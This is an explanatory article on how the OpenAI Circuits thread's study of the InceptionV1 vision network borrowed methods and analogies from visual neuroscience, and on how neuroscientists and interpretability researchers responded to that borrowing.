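# Neuroscience analogies in vision circuit analysis and neuroscientists' responses

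## Visual neuroscience, InceptionV1 and the Circuits thread

Circuit analysis is a way of studying an artificial neural network by examining its individual neurons and the numerical weights that connect them. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI applied it to InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and published the results as the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, took several of its methods from visual neuroscience, the study of how the brain processes what the eyes receive. It also compared some of the network's neurons with cells in the visual cortex. Some neuroscientists joined in this reasoning, while others thought the group was repeating mistakes neuroscience had already made.

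### How a neuroscientist characterizes a visual neuron

A neuron sends signals by firing electrical pulses, called spikes, that each last about two milliseconds. To record them, an experimenter lowers a thin electrode into an animal's brain until it picks up the spikes of a single cell, and then shows the animal patterns of light.

The first step is to find the cell's receptive field. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) defined it as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. In primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, receptive fields are small, about half a degree to one degree of visual angle according to Kreiman's textbook chapter, *Adventures into Terra Incognita*.

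Once experimenters know where to put the stimulus, they vary one property of it and hold the rest fixed. In *Lecture 14* of a cognitive science course at Edinburgh, Hennig gives the standard example, in which the experimenter shows a bar at a series of orientations and plots the cell's activity against the angle. The plot is called a tuning curve. Its peak shows which orientation the cell responds to most strongly, and its width shows how selective the cell is.

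Neuroscientists call the stimulus that evokes the most spikes from a cell its preferred stimulus. Kreiman points out that "preferred" is an anthropomorphism, since a neuron has no preferences and fires whenever its combined inputs exceed a threshold. In practice, the preferred stimulus is also only the most effective of those tested. Even a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, each either black or white, allows more than 33 million patterns, and showing each for a tenth of a second would take over five weeks. A conventional recording from one cell lasts a couple of hours, so experimenters choose stimuli by hunch, precedent and sometimes luck.

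### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made the discovery on which most of this field rests partly by luck. In 1958 they were recording from the visual cortex of cats, using the small round spots of light that worked well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells hardly responded. Then, as they inserted a slide with a black dot into their apparatus, a cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research). The cell was responding to the moving edge of the slide, not to the dot.

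Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, reported on 45 such cells, which they studied closely for two to nine hours each. They shone a small spot of light at one place after another and mapped where it raised the cell's firing and where it suppressed it. Retinal cells have round receptive fields, with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround or the reverse. In the cortical cells, the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side, typically as a long narrow strip of one kind with a flank of the other kind on each side. This layout explained why orientation mattered. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light, 1 degree wide and 8 degrees long, covered its excitatory strip. It did not respond to a horizontal slit across the same spot, which lit only a little of the strip and much of the inhibitory flanks. It also did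 not respond to a large spot that covered the whole field.

Three years later the pair had a larger sample of 303 cells, and they classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell's field has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. Light adds up within a region and cancels between regions, and a map of the regions roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. Complex cells did not follow these rules. A complex cell still responded only to a particular orientation, but the stimulus could fall almost anywhere in the field. One responded to a vertical edge at any position across about 16 degrees. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, a 2021 paper, gives the modern form of the distinction using striped patterns. At the right orientation, a complex cell responds strongly for a wide range of positions of the light and dark bands, while a simple cell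 responds only when the bands line up with its field.

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring scheme for simple and complex cells. Signals from the retina reach the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the middle of the brain whose cells have round receptive fields like those of the retina. In their scheme, a simple cell receives input from several relay cells whose fields lie along a straight line, so it responds best to a line. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly shifted fields, so an edge at any of those positions excites it.

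They described the scheme as tentative and had no direct evidence for it. They wrote that ideally one would establish what a cortical cell responds to and then examine, one by one, the receptive fields of all the cells that feed it. The techniques of 1962 seemed to them "hopelessly inadequate" for that.

Hubel and Wiesel found the same types in monkeys, but in very different proportions. *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reports on 272 macaque cells, of which only 25 were definitely simple, 177 were complex, and 53 were what they called hypercomplex, a type that stops responding when a line grows too long. They doubted that simple cells were really so rare, because these cells seemed to be small and hard to isolate with an electrode, and some of the electrode tracks had stopped short of the depth where they are most common. A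 count of cell types in cortex therefore depends partly on which cells an electrode can record. This problem does not arise in an artificial network, where every unit can be inspected.

### From V1 to inferotemporal cortex

V1 is the first area in the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that leads to object recognition. The main route runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, where some cells respond selectively to complex shapes such as faces. Receptive fields grow along this route, from under a degree to several or even tens of degrees, and responses come later. In one set of recordings from anaesthetized macaques, the average delay was roughly 66 milliseconds in V1 and 104 in V4.

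The sequence is an approximation. Some fibres run directly from V1 to V4, and almost every connection from an earlier area to a later one has a counterpart running back. Attention to a location raises firing by 5 to 30 percent, with the stronger effects in V4. Researchers also agree less about what cells respond to in areas beyond V1. They have described V4 cells in terms of curvature, colour, texture and shape, but Kreiman reports no unified theory of these areas. He mentions with some sympathy the idea that many of these cells have tuning that no short English phrase can capture. So when someone compares a "curve detector" in a network with a cell in V4, what the V4 cell responds to is itself unsettled.

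### Convolutional networks

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network that researchers at Google built in 2014. Its artificial neurons, or units, each carry out a short calculation. A unit multiplies every input by a weight, which is a stored number, positive or negative, and adds up the products and a constant. If the total is positive the unit passes it on. If it is negative the unit outputs zero. This last step goes by the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols:

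output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. A positive weight does the work of an excitatory connection and a negative weight that of an inhibitory one. The ReLU matters more than its simplicity suggests: without some such nonlinear step, any stack of these sums would reduce to a single sum.

Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the image's pixels as input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, describe each layer as turning its input into a slightly more abstract representation. The weights are learned rather than set by hand. During training, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on labelled photographs. For InceptionV1, these photographs came from ImageNet,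 a collection with a thousand categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds.

"Convolutional" means that each unit receives input only from a small patch of the previous layer, say 5 by 5 positions, and that the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. For example, a unit with two weights, −1 and +1, can detect an edge in a row of six pixels with brightnesses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Multiplying each pair of neighboring pixels by the weights and adding the products gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. An edge from light to dark would give −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so detecting it takes a second unit with the opposite weights.

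A channel is the grid of results from applying one set of weights at different positions. In a brain, two cells that respond to vertical edges in different parts of the visual field each have their own synapses, whereas a convolutional network uses the same weights at both positions. With the standard input of 224 × 224 pixels, a channel in the first layer of InceptionV1 has 112 × 112 positions, and so represents 12,544 copies of the same neuron. Understanding one copy is enough to understand them all, apart from complications at the image border, so the Circuits thread treats a whole channel as a single neuron, or unit.

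The early articles of the thread deal mainly with the first five layers, which between them hold 1,056 units.

| Layer | Units (channels) | Copies of each unit | Examples of what units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 12,544 | edges, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 3,136 | edges, regardless of which side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3,136 | lines, corners, tiny curves |
| mixed3a | 256 | 784 | small circles, fine texture next to coarse |
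| mixed3b | 480 | 784 | larger curves, object boundaries |

The layers after the third are called "mixed" because each contains several parallel branches. In some branches, signals pass through a small set of intermediate channels before reaching the 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 weights. To display the weights between two units in such a branch, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two stages together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

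The word "layer" can be confusing because it means different things in neuroscience and in neural networks. Every visual area of the cortex has six anatomical layers, and Kreiman warns that these have no direct link to the layers of a network. People who compare the two systems usually match a network layer with a whole cortical area.

### A resemblance partly built in

Convolutional networks resemble the visual system partly by design. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network that recognizes patterns wherever they appear in an image, and explicitly modelled it on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual system. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells, named after simple cells, respond to a feature at one position. C-cells, named after complex cells, each take input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and respond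 strongly whenever at least one of them does. Fukushima arranged the cells in planes, the forerunners of channels in modern convolutional networks. Within a plane, every cell has the same pattern of input weights, shifted from place to place.

Fukushima knew that his neocognitron idealized the visual system. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since some fibres run straight from the relay nucleus to complex cells. It was also unknown whether real synapses keep identical patterns from one position to the next, as his model assumed. Unlike InceptionV1, the neocognitron organized itself without labelled examples. Later convolutional networks mainly kept its architecture, in which units read small patches of input, weights repeat across positions, and receptive fields grow from layer to layer.

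From about 2014, neuroscientists in turn used artificial networks to model the visual cortex. Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and their colleagues took networks optimized to recognize objects, not to fit neural data, and showed them the same images that monkeys had seen. They fitted weighted sums of the units' outputs to the recorded responses of cortical neurons, then tested the predictions on images held back from the fitting. Networks that recognized objects better also tended to predict inferotemporal responses better, and intermediate layers best matched V4. Yamins and DiCarlo called this approach goal-driven modelling. Olah and colleagues cite work of this kind as a reason for optimism that networks and brains share features. It is weaker support than it may seem for a claim about single units, because a weighted sum of hundreds of units can predict a neuron well even when none of those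 units behaves like it.

Because of this shared ancestry, some resemblances are not evidence that networks and brains arrive at similar solutions. InceptionV1's design gives early units small receptive fields and later units large ones, and it places the same detector all over the image. But the architecture does not require any first-layer unit to respond to edges, or curve detectors to come in sets covering the full range of orientations. The network learned both from training on photographs. Resemblances in such learned features are stronger evidence, although the choice of photographs also influences what the network learns, as its many dog detectors show.

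### The Circuits thread

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020, and the Circuits thread ran into 2021. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, all at OpenAI, wrote the essay. Distill published the thread in an experimental format that combined short articles with critical commentary from invited outsiders. *Zoom In* proposed treating a trained network as an object of natural science, much as a biologist would an organism, and spending thousands of hours studying its individual neurons and weights.

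Their most distinctive tool is feature visualization, which searches for the image that activates a unit most strongly, something neuroscientists recording from cortex have to guess at. The procedure usually starts from random noise. Because the network is a known mathematical function, a computer can calculate for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it slightly would raise the unit's output. It adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the output and repeats this many times, usually with a constraint that keeps the image from becoming meaningless speckle. For a curve detector, the resulting image contains curves. Olah and colleagues see this as establishing a causal link between the feature and the response, since everything in the final image is there because it made the unit more active.

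An image made to excite a unit as much as possible may not resemble anything in ordinary photographs, and a single image may miss a second, unrelated cause of firing. The researchers therefore also collected ImageNet photographs that activated each unit strongly or moderately. One unit in a later layer responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers called such units polysemantic and admitted that they were a major obstacle to the whole programme.

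The essay makes three claims about neural networks, which it describes as speculative. The first is that features are the basic building blocks of a network and that people can understand them. A feature is a property of the input that a single unit, or a weighted combination of units in one layer, responds to. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks whose weights a researcher can read as an algorithm, such as one that builds a circle detector from curve detectors. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

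The evidence for the three claims in "Zoom In" was uneven. The paper supported the claims about features and circuits with worked examples from InceptionV1. Its evidence for universality, which it called anecdotal, was that curve detectors and a few other low-level features had also turned up in several other image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. "Zoom In" raised the extension to brains only as a question that would become tempting if universality held among artificial networks. It suggested that the strongest evidence would be a feature that researchers found first in a network and only afterwards in an animal.

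## The circuits authors' case for interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues made three claims, about features, circuits and universality, and also had to explain how anyone could check them. In 2020, interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) had no agreed method for checking such claims. Much of *Zoom In* argues for borrowing one from natural science.

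### Small claims about small parts

The argument starts from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. A community that has one can work on solving puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. A community without one, because its field is new or because a crisis has weakened the old paradigm, struggles to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability fitted Kuhn's picture of a new field because its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Ian Goodfellow, a deep learning researcher, had said in an interview, "I don't think we even have the right definitions."

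Researchers trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark that would score each interpretability method, while those trained in human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Both test whether a method is useful, but a useful explanation can be false. For example, a heat map laid over a photograph might help people guess when a classifier will fail while misrepresenting what the classifier computes.

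Olah and colleagues preferred the standard of natural science, under which a researcher makes a claim about the network that an observation could refute. They suggested that so few people worked this way because a whole network is so complicated that hardly any general statement about its behaviour is reliably true, and because it is hard to say exactly what the interesting statements would be.

The circuits authors' solution was to make claims about much smaller parts of a network. One example is a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dog heads. On their account, one pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirror-image pathway detects heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other for several layers, then a later unit takes input from both, so it responds to a head facing either way. Training could have produced something much cruder, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes,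 fur and snout.

These two accounts predict different results if a researcher cuts the connections from the left-facing pathway to the final unit. On the two-pathway account, the unit should lose much of its response to left-facing heads and keep its response to right-facing ones. The loss would be only partial because, as the researchers noted, some parts of the head also reach the later units by more direct routes. On the jumble account, both responses should fall by about the same amount. The researchers had not made such an edit when they published the essay, but planned it for a later article. They pointed out that the effect of an edit can be worked out mathematically if the circuit is small enough.

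This rigour limits the scope of the claims. A true statement about the dog-head circuit does not explain why the network misclassifies a particular photograph. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, which would act as a foundation for the rest of interpretability. They gave no example of anyone doing this, and it is the least supported step in the argument.

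### Hooke, Schwann and the periodic table

The essay draws many comparisons with the history of science. Olah and colleagues use Robert Hooke's work to answer the complaint that interpretability is too qualitative to count as science. By their account, microscopes languished for around fifty years before Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, but it changed what biologists studied, since cell biology is not just more careful zoology. The researchers hoped that looking at single units and weights would have a similar effect.

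The example shows that a qualitative discovery can found a science, but it gives no way to tell a discovery from an artefact of the instrument. Four years later, Olah and Adam Jermyn, his colleague at the AI company Anthropic, tried to fill that gap in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They proposed looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern that is too detailed to be noise and that cannot have come from the measuring method or anything else besides the object being studied. Hooke's cells pass this test, and Olah and Jermyn argue that the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 do too. Some saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels behind a network's decision, fail it because most of their detail comes from the original photograph. Passing the test shows only that some structure exists. Olah and Jermyn concede that people could still argue about how to interpret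 the curve weights, and that researchers fool themselves very easily with qualitative work.

Olah and colleagues use Theodor Schwann's example to argue that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it may prove false. In 1839 Schwann made three claims about cells. Two survive in modern biology: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues modelled their own three claims on Schwann's, but they also intended them partly as advice about how it is useful to understand networks. This advice is harder to refute than the factual part, which an experiment can refute, and it brings back the standard of usefulness that they try to replace in the rest of their argument.

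The idea of a circuit motif comes from systems biology, where it means a pattern that recurs in a complex graph, such as a gene regulation network. Understanding a motif makes every circuit that contains it easier to understand, so researchers who propose to study networks weight by weight may not have to start afresh each time. The researchers had seen several motifs in InceptionV1. In one, which they called equivariance, the weights of a family of units rotate along with the orientation that each unit detects. In another, unioning over cases, the network detects variants separately and then combines them, as it does with left- and right-facing dog heads. They thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

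The most ambitious comparison is to the periodic table. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied to every vision model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared that situation to a world in which every species' cells had completely different organelles, so that studying cells in general would hardly make sense.

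Later in 2020 the group sorted the units of the first five layers into families and again invoked Dmitri Mendeleev. In a well-known but disputed story, he arrived at the periodic table by shuffling cards with the elements written on them. The group used the comparison more modestly this time, to justify sorting units before it had a theory to explain the families. Biologists, too, classified species long before they had genetics or a theory of evolution. The group admitted that its families were ad hoc. It suspected that some were real and called many others categories of convenience.

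### Seven arguments that a unit detects curves

A natural science needs standards of evidence, and Olah and colleagues proposed theirs using the example of curve detectors in layer mixed3b, each tuned to one orientation. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves, and recommended using the same kinds of argument to test other features.

| Argument | What the researchers do | Where it comes from |
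|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimize images to excite the unit and check that curves appear | Machine learning; the computer needs the weights |
| Dataset examples | Inspect photographs that excite the unit strongly or moderately | Visual neuroscience |
| Synthetic examples | Draw curves, lines and corners and measure the response to each | Visual neuroscience |
| Joint tuning | Rotate an image and check that one unit's response gives way to the next unit's | Visual neuroscience |
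| Implementation | Read from the incoming weights how the unit detects a curve | Reading the weights |
| Use | Check that later units use it to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes | Reading the weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand to carry out the supposed algorithm and compare the results | Writing new weights |

The arguments support one another because each has a different weakness. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors show clocks, so dataset examples alone might suggest that it detects clocks. Simple drawings of curves can settle the question because they contain no clocks. But drawings cover only the shapes someone thought to draw, while feature visualization doesn't have this limit.

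In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) separated four claims that people conflate when they say a unit detects curves. These are that the unit responds to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies them (causality), that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures (generality), that it has no important second function (purity), and that the units together cover all orientations (family). They relied on feature visualization for causality, drawn stimuli for generality and joint tuning for the family claim.

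Purity was the hardest to establish, because it required showing that the unit responded to nothing but curves. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing direction, without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit. The labels separated well by strength of response, but the unit also responded to many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. The researchers then found faint curves in many of these images using attribution, which multiplies each input to the unit by its weight to show what contributed to the response. After hundreds of pictures, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The group concluded that in such cases the unit seemed to be a "superhuman curve detector".

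That may well be right, but it weakens the test. One of the authors labelled the images, and when a label didn't match the unit's response, the group used a picture computed from the network's weights to decide which was right. Having a second person label the same images would have been a better check.

In *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), Cammarata and five co-authors built a small network by hand, using the algorithm they think InceptionV1 uses to detect curves. Its units responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This shows that the algorithm is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Different mechanisms can behave alike, however, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm has to come from its weights.

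Olah and colleagues wrote that the seven arguments "seem to meet the evidentiary standards we understand to be used in neuroscience". They did not spell out those standards, but the comparison is fair if they meant Hubel and Wiesel's evidence for orientation tuning, which also rested on responses to simple shapes. The circuits work went further on wiring, because Cammarata and colleagues could look up the kind of connections that Hubel and Wiesel could only propose. Other researchers could also repeat the test with drawn curves on the identical network, as *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) did.

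The claim is weaker in two ways. First, the disagreement over V4 cells suggests that the usual evidence for tuning does not settle a cell's function. Second, the group applied all seven arguments to very few units. Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve family and spent months on it, while many other units in the early layers got a few minutes each. For most of InceptionV1, the group relied on two arguments, feature visualization and dataset examples. It defended this quicker method by arguing that the two together are already strong evidence, and that the researchers had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance.

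### Falsifiability and the small weights

Olah and colleagues qualified their fifth argument, that they could read a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, by adding that "there are many smaller weights we don't understand the role of." If their account covers only the large weights, it is not obvious what editing the smaller ones would refute.

The size of a neuron's small weights does not by itself show whether they can be ignored. A curve detector in mixed3b, for example, takes input from the 256 units of the previous layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each, so it has 6,400 weights. Suppose that 100 of them equal 0.5, the other 6,300 have a size of 0.01, and every input is 1. The large weights then contribute 50 to the total. If the small weights are all positive, they contribute 63, which is more than the large ones. If their signs are random, they nearly cancel and typically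 add up to about 0.8 in either direction.

A more careful version of the claim is still falsifiable. If the large weights explain the unit, setting all the others to zero should hardly change its responses. The handwritten circuit comes close to this test, because it leaves out everything the researchers did not understand. But matching InceptionV1 on clean drawings of curves does not show how much the small weights matter in cluttered photographs.

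Later work on extracting circuits from networks gives reasons for caution. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* isolates the parts of a network that serve particular categories, and suggests that the full network may need inhibition to keep competing pathways from interfering with one another. A circuit can therefore work in isolation but lack something the network needs when all its pathways are active. In language models, the extracted circuit also depends on how researchers remove the other parts. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that setting their activity to zero usually gives a smaller circuit than setting it to its average value.

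The broad claim that features are the basic units of a network is harder to refute than any claim about one circuit. Researchers who can't explain a unit can say that it is polysemantic, or that the real feature is a combination of units nobody has found yet. *Curve Detectors* contains a mild case of a description changing to fit the evidence. One unit in layer mixed4a seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs then suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, so the group described it as a detector of tilted circles and cited it as a sign that interpretability can be subjective. The new description may be better, but it also needs to be tested.

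Seven months after *Zoom In*, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that the field relied too much on intuition and that this had already caused some illusory progress. They included measuring the meaning of single neurons among the methods at risk. In a tutorial with the same title, Morcos (2021) quoted Karl Popper's dictum that a scientific statement about reality must be falsifiable. Both sides appealed to falsifiability but disagreed about how well the research met that standard.

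### Did the field already have a paradigm?

Many people still use Kuhn's term "pre-paradigmatic" to describe mechanistic interpretability, the line of research that grew out of the circuits work. Lee Sharkey disagreed in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

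Interpretability has borrowed many ideas from neuroscience, including that networks represent things, that many units can share a representation, and that simple representations build up into abstract ones. Sharkey says that collecting the images that most excite a unit is basically what Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959. Switching units off corresponds to burning or cooling parts of a brain. The two fields even share an idea of what makes a finding worthwhile. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network in 2021.

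On this view, the circuits researchers ran into trouble because they had borrowed too little from neuroscience. Polysemantic units struck them as an unwelcome anomaly, although neuroscientists had long known of similar cells and called the phenomenon mixed selectivity. Sharkey did not think neuroscience was a good field to inherit from, since computational neuroscience has itself made slow progress. Sharkey also conceded in the post that whether interpretability is pre-paradigmatic is partly subjective. The field could validly be called pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning, where it had to fight for recognition and for agreed facts and methods.

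A commenter with a neuroscience background replied in the LessWrong thread under *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that several of the parallels were shallow. The commenter argued that crediting the shared ideas to neuroscience is a stretch, because they date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate, and that turning something up or down to see what happens is the most basic experiment in any science. The commenter found a few parallels more convincing, such as using dimensionality reduction to look for cycles in a network's activity. The commenter also agreed that computational neuroscience was the best candidate for a parent field other than machine learning, but called this "a low bar".

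Adam Shai, another commenter, largely accepted Sharkey's history but drew the gloomier conclusion that neuroscience lacked the right framework as well as good access to brains. As weak evidence, Shai noted that researchers had for a few years had an intelligent system that was easy to experiment on, and had not got very far with neuroscience's approach. Shai also suspected that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" usually mean that the field currently has no good paradigm. Daniel Tan had already argued that mechanistic interpretability has none in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024), which also cites Kuhn's view that research without a paradigm amounts to gathering facts more or less at random.

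That weaker description is easier to defend, and it fits what Olah and colleagues did. They appealed to neuroscience's standards of evidence, which already existed but which interpretability researchers as a community had not adopted. The word matters less than the methods, because if the group borrowed them from an established science, it also took on any flaws they had. Sharkey doubted that the dispute should change what researchers do, and wrote that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

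### From biology to software and back

Two years after *Zoom In*, Olah used a different comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, published in June 2022, likens a network to a compiled computer program, available only as machine instructions without the source code. The weights correspond to the instructions, the architecture to the processor that runs them, the units' activations to the program's memory, and a unit or feature to a variable. The task is then to reverse engineer the program. Cammarata and co-authors had already described *Curve Circuits* as reverse engineering the year before.

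The software comparison explains why a network's parts are worth studying, which the biological comparison leaves unclear. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and nobody can test a network on more than a tiny fraction of the possible lists. Programmers get round the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does with any input. They can read it only if they know what the variables stand for. So Olah concluded that finding understandable units or features is arguably the central task of the field. Polysemantic units make this harder, much as a program is harder to read if it stores unrelated things in the same byte. Olah also admits in the essay that a satisfying definition of "feature" is surprisingly hard to give, which is a weak point in a programme whose first claim is about features.

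Programs are also an imperfect model, because nobody writes a network's weights the way programmers write code. Anthropic opened its 2025 announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, by explaining that language models learn their own strategies in training, and that these are "inscrutable" to the developers. The accompanying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), returned to biology, comparing training to evolution because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. It also reused the microscope analogy, compared features to cells while warning against taking this too literally, and likened its maps of connections to a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of the brain. It still called the field pre-paradigmatic.

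Their experiments include the kind of test that *Zoom In* had promised. They asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Their analysis suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital. If so, replacing the internal features for Texas with those for California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. The researchers edited activity rather than weights, but they followed the logic of the 2020 essay by using a claim about a mechanism to predict what an intervention would do.

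The limits also resemble those of 2020. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They traced their circuits in a more readable substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly, so they had to confirm each result in the original.

The choice between usefulness and truth has since become a dispute about the field's goals. Supporters of "pragmatic" interpretability want researchers to measure progress by results on tasks relevant to AI safety. In the discussion around *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, one critic objects that the field cannot apply both standards at once. The critic argues that if researchers measure progress by task results, interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model's internals. Researchers would then continue whatever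 work scores well, whether or not it has explained anything.

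## Neuroscientists who treat it as a shared science

Before publishing *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues presented its ideas informally at the Redwood Center, a theoretical neuroscience institute in Berkeley, and received comments from a number of neuroscientists. The main record of these exchanges is the essay's acknowledgements, which give the group's account of the advice rather than the neuroscientists' own words.

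### Advice before publication

Brian Wandell, who studies human vision at Stanford, had the clearest influence. In 2019 he pressed the group about not using tuning curves, and about the importance of families of neurons. Both ideas are prominent in the published essay. The joint tuning argument, for example, compares the responses of neighbouring curve detectors as an image rotates. This is better evidence than one unit's tuning curve, because a single unit might respond to curves at 30 degrees for some unrelated reason, but chance is unlikely to produce a set of units that respond in turn around the full circle. The group thought Wandell's pressure had made the work much stronger.

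Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn discussed possible connections to neuroscience in depth, and Barry helped introduce Cammarata to the idea of circuit motifs. The group also thanked Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley neuroscientist known for a theory of how V1 represents images, for comments and support.

In their essay, Olah and colleagues thanked neuroscientists for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work", but this does not show that those neuroscientists endorsed the work. At least some of their comments were critical, and Olah and colleagues do not say whether the critics thought the group had fixed the weaknesses. They also do not name the neuroscientists who suggested looking for high-low frequency detectors in animals, which Ding and co-authors later did in mice. Papers written by neuroscientists, including one that Sanborn co-authored, explain more fully why a neuroscientist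 might welcome this kind of work.

### One problem in two kinds of network

Brains and trained networks both contain vast numbers of simple units, and neither was designed to be understood by people. Researchers studying either one want to know how the units' activity produces the behaviour of the whole. If this is one problem, methods that work on brains are worth trying on networks, and vice versa. Barrett, Morcos and Macke had already argued for exchange in both directions in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018). Supporting this exchange did not mean approving of how interpretability researchers used it. Two years later, Morcos warned that interpretability relied too much on intuition.

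Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long review with Sanborn among its authors, apply this reasoning to the circuits work directly. They write that early interpretability research on image classifiers "no doubt would be familiar to Hubel & Wiesel", because it measured tuning curves, searched for the most effective stimuli and traced circuits from layer to layer. They add that the study of curve detectors could be seen as repeating what neuroscientists had done when they mapped responses to contours in V1, V2 and V4. They also list parallel methods in the two fields, of which these are some:

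| Purpose | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Find what a unit responds to | Show the animal bars, gratings or photographs | Feed in drawn stimuli, or optimize an image |
| Find out whether a unit matters | Stimulate or silence cells with electrodes or light | Switch units off, or replace their activity with activity from another input |
| Test what information a group of units carries | Train a decoder on recordings | Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations |
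| Compare two systems | Check whether the same pairs of stimuli evoke similar activity in both | Do the same with two networks or two layers |
| Split mixed responses into simpler parts | Sparse coding and related methods | Sparse autoencoders |

Mineault and colleagues think some of neuroscience's tools do not carry over to AI interpretability. Many exist to get the most out of noisy recordings from a small sample of cells, so a researcher who has the whole network on a computer does not need them. Others suit systems with feedback loops, whose activity evolves over time, while InceptionV1 and many later networks pass signals only forwards. Mineault and colleagues also allow that interpretability may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. They see more unexplored promise in what interpretability can offer neuroscience, and call AI interpretability "an ideal neuroscience"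 in which researchers can measure and edit everything.

In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) think neuroscience still has plenty to offer, mainly a way of organizing questions. They use the three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. At the computational level, for example, a cash register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add the last digits first and carry any ten over to the next column. At the implementation level, it might do this with gears or silicon. Different algorithms can do the same addition, and different machines can run the same algorithm.

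They think most interpretability research has worked on implementation, with some recent progress on algorithms, and has neglected the computational level. They want researchers to establish what a system does before looking for the parts that do it. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow made this point in 1961, when he remarked how puzzling a wing would be to someone who did not know that birds fly.

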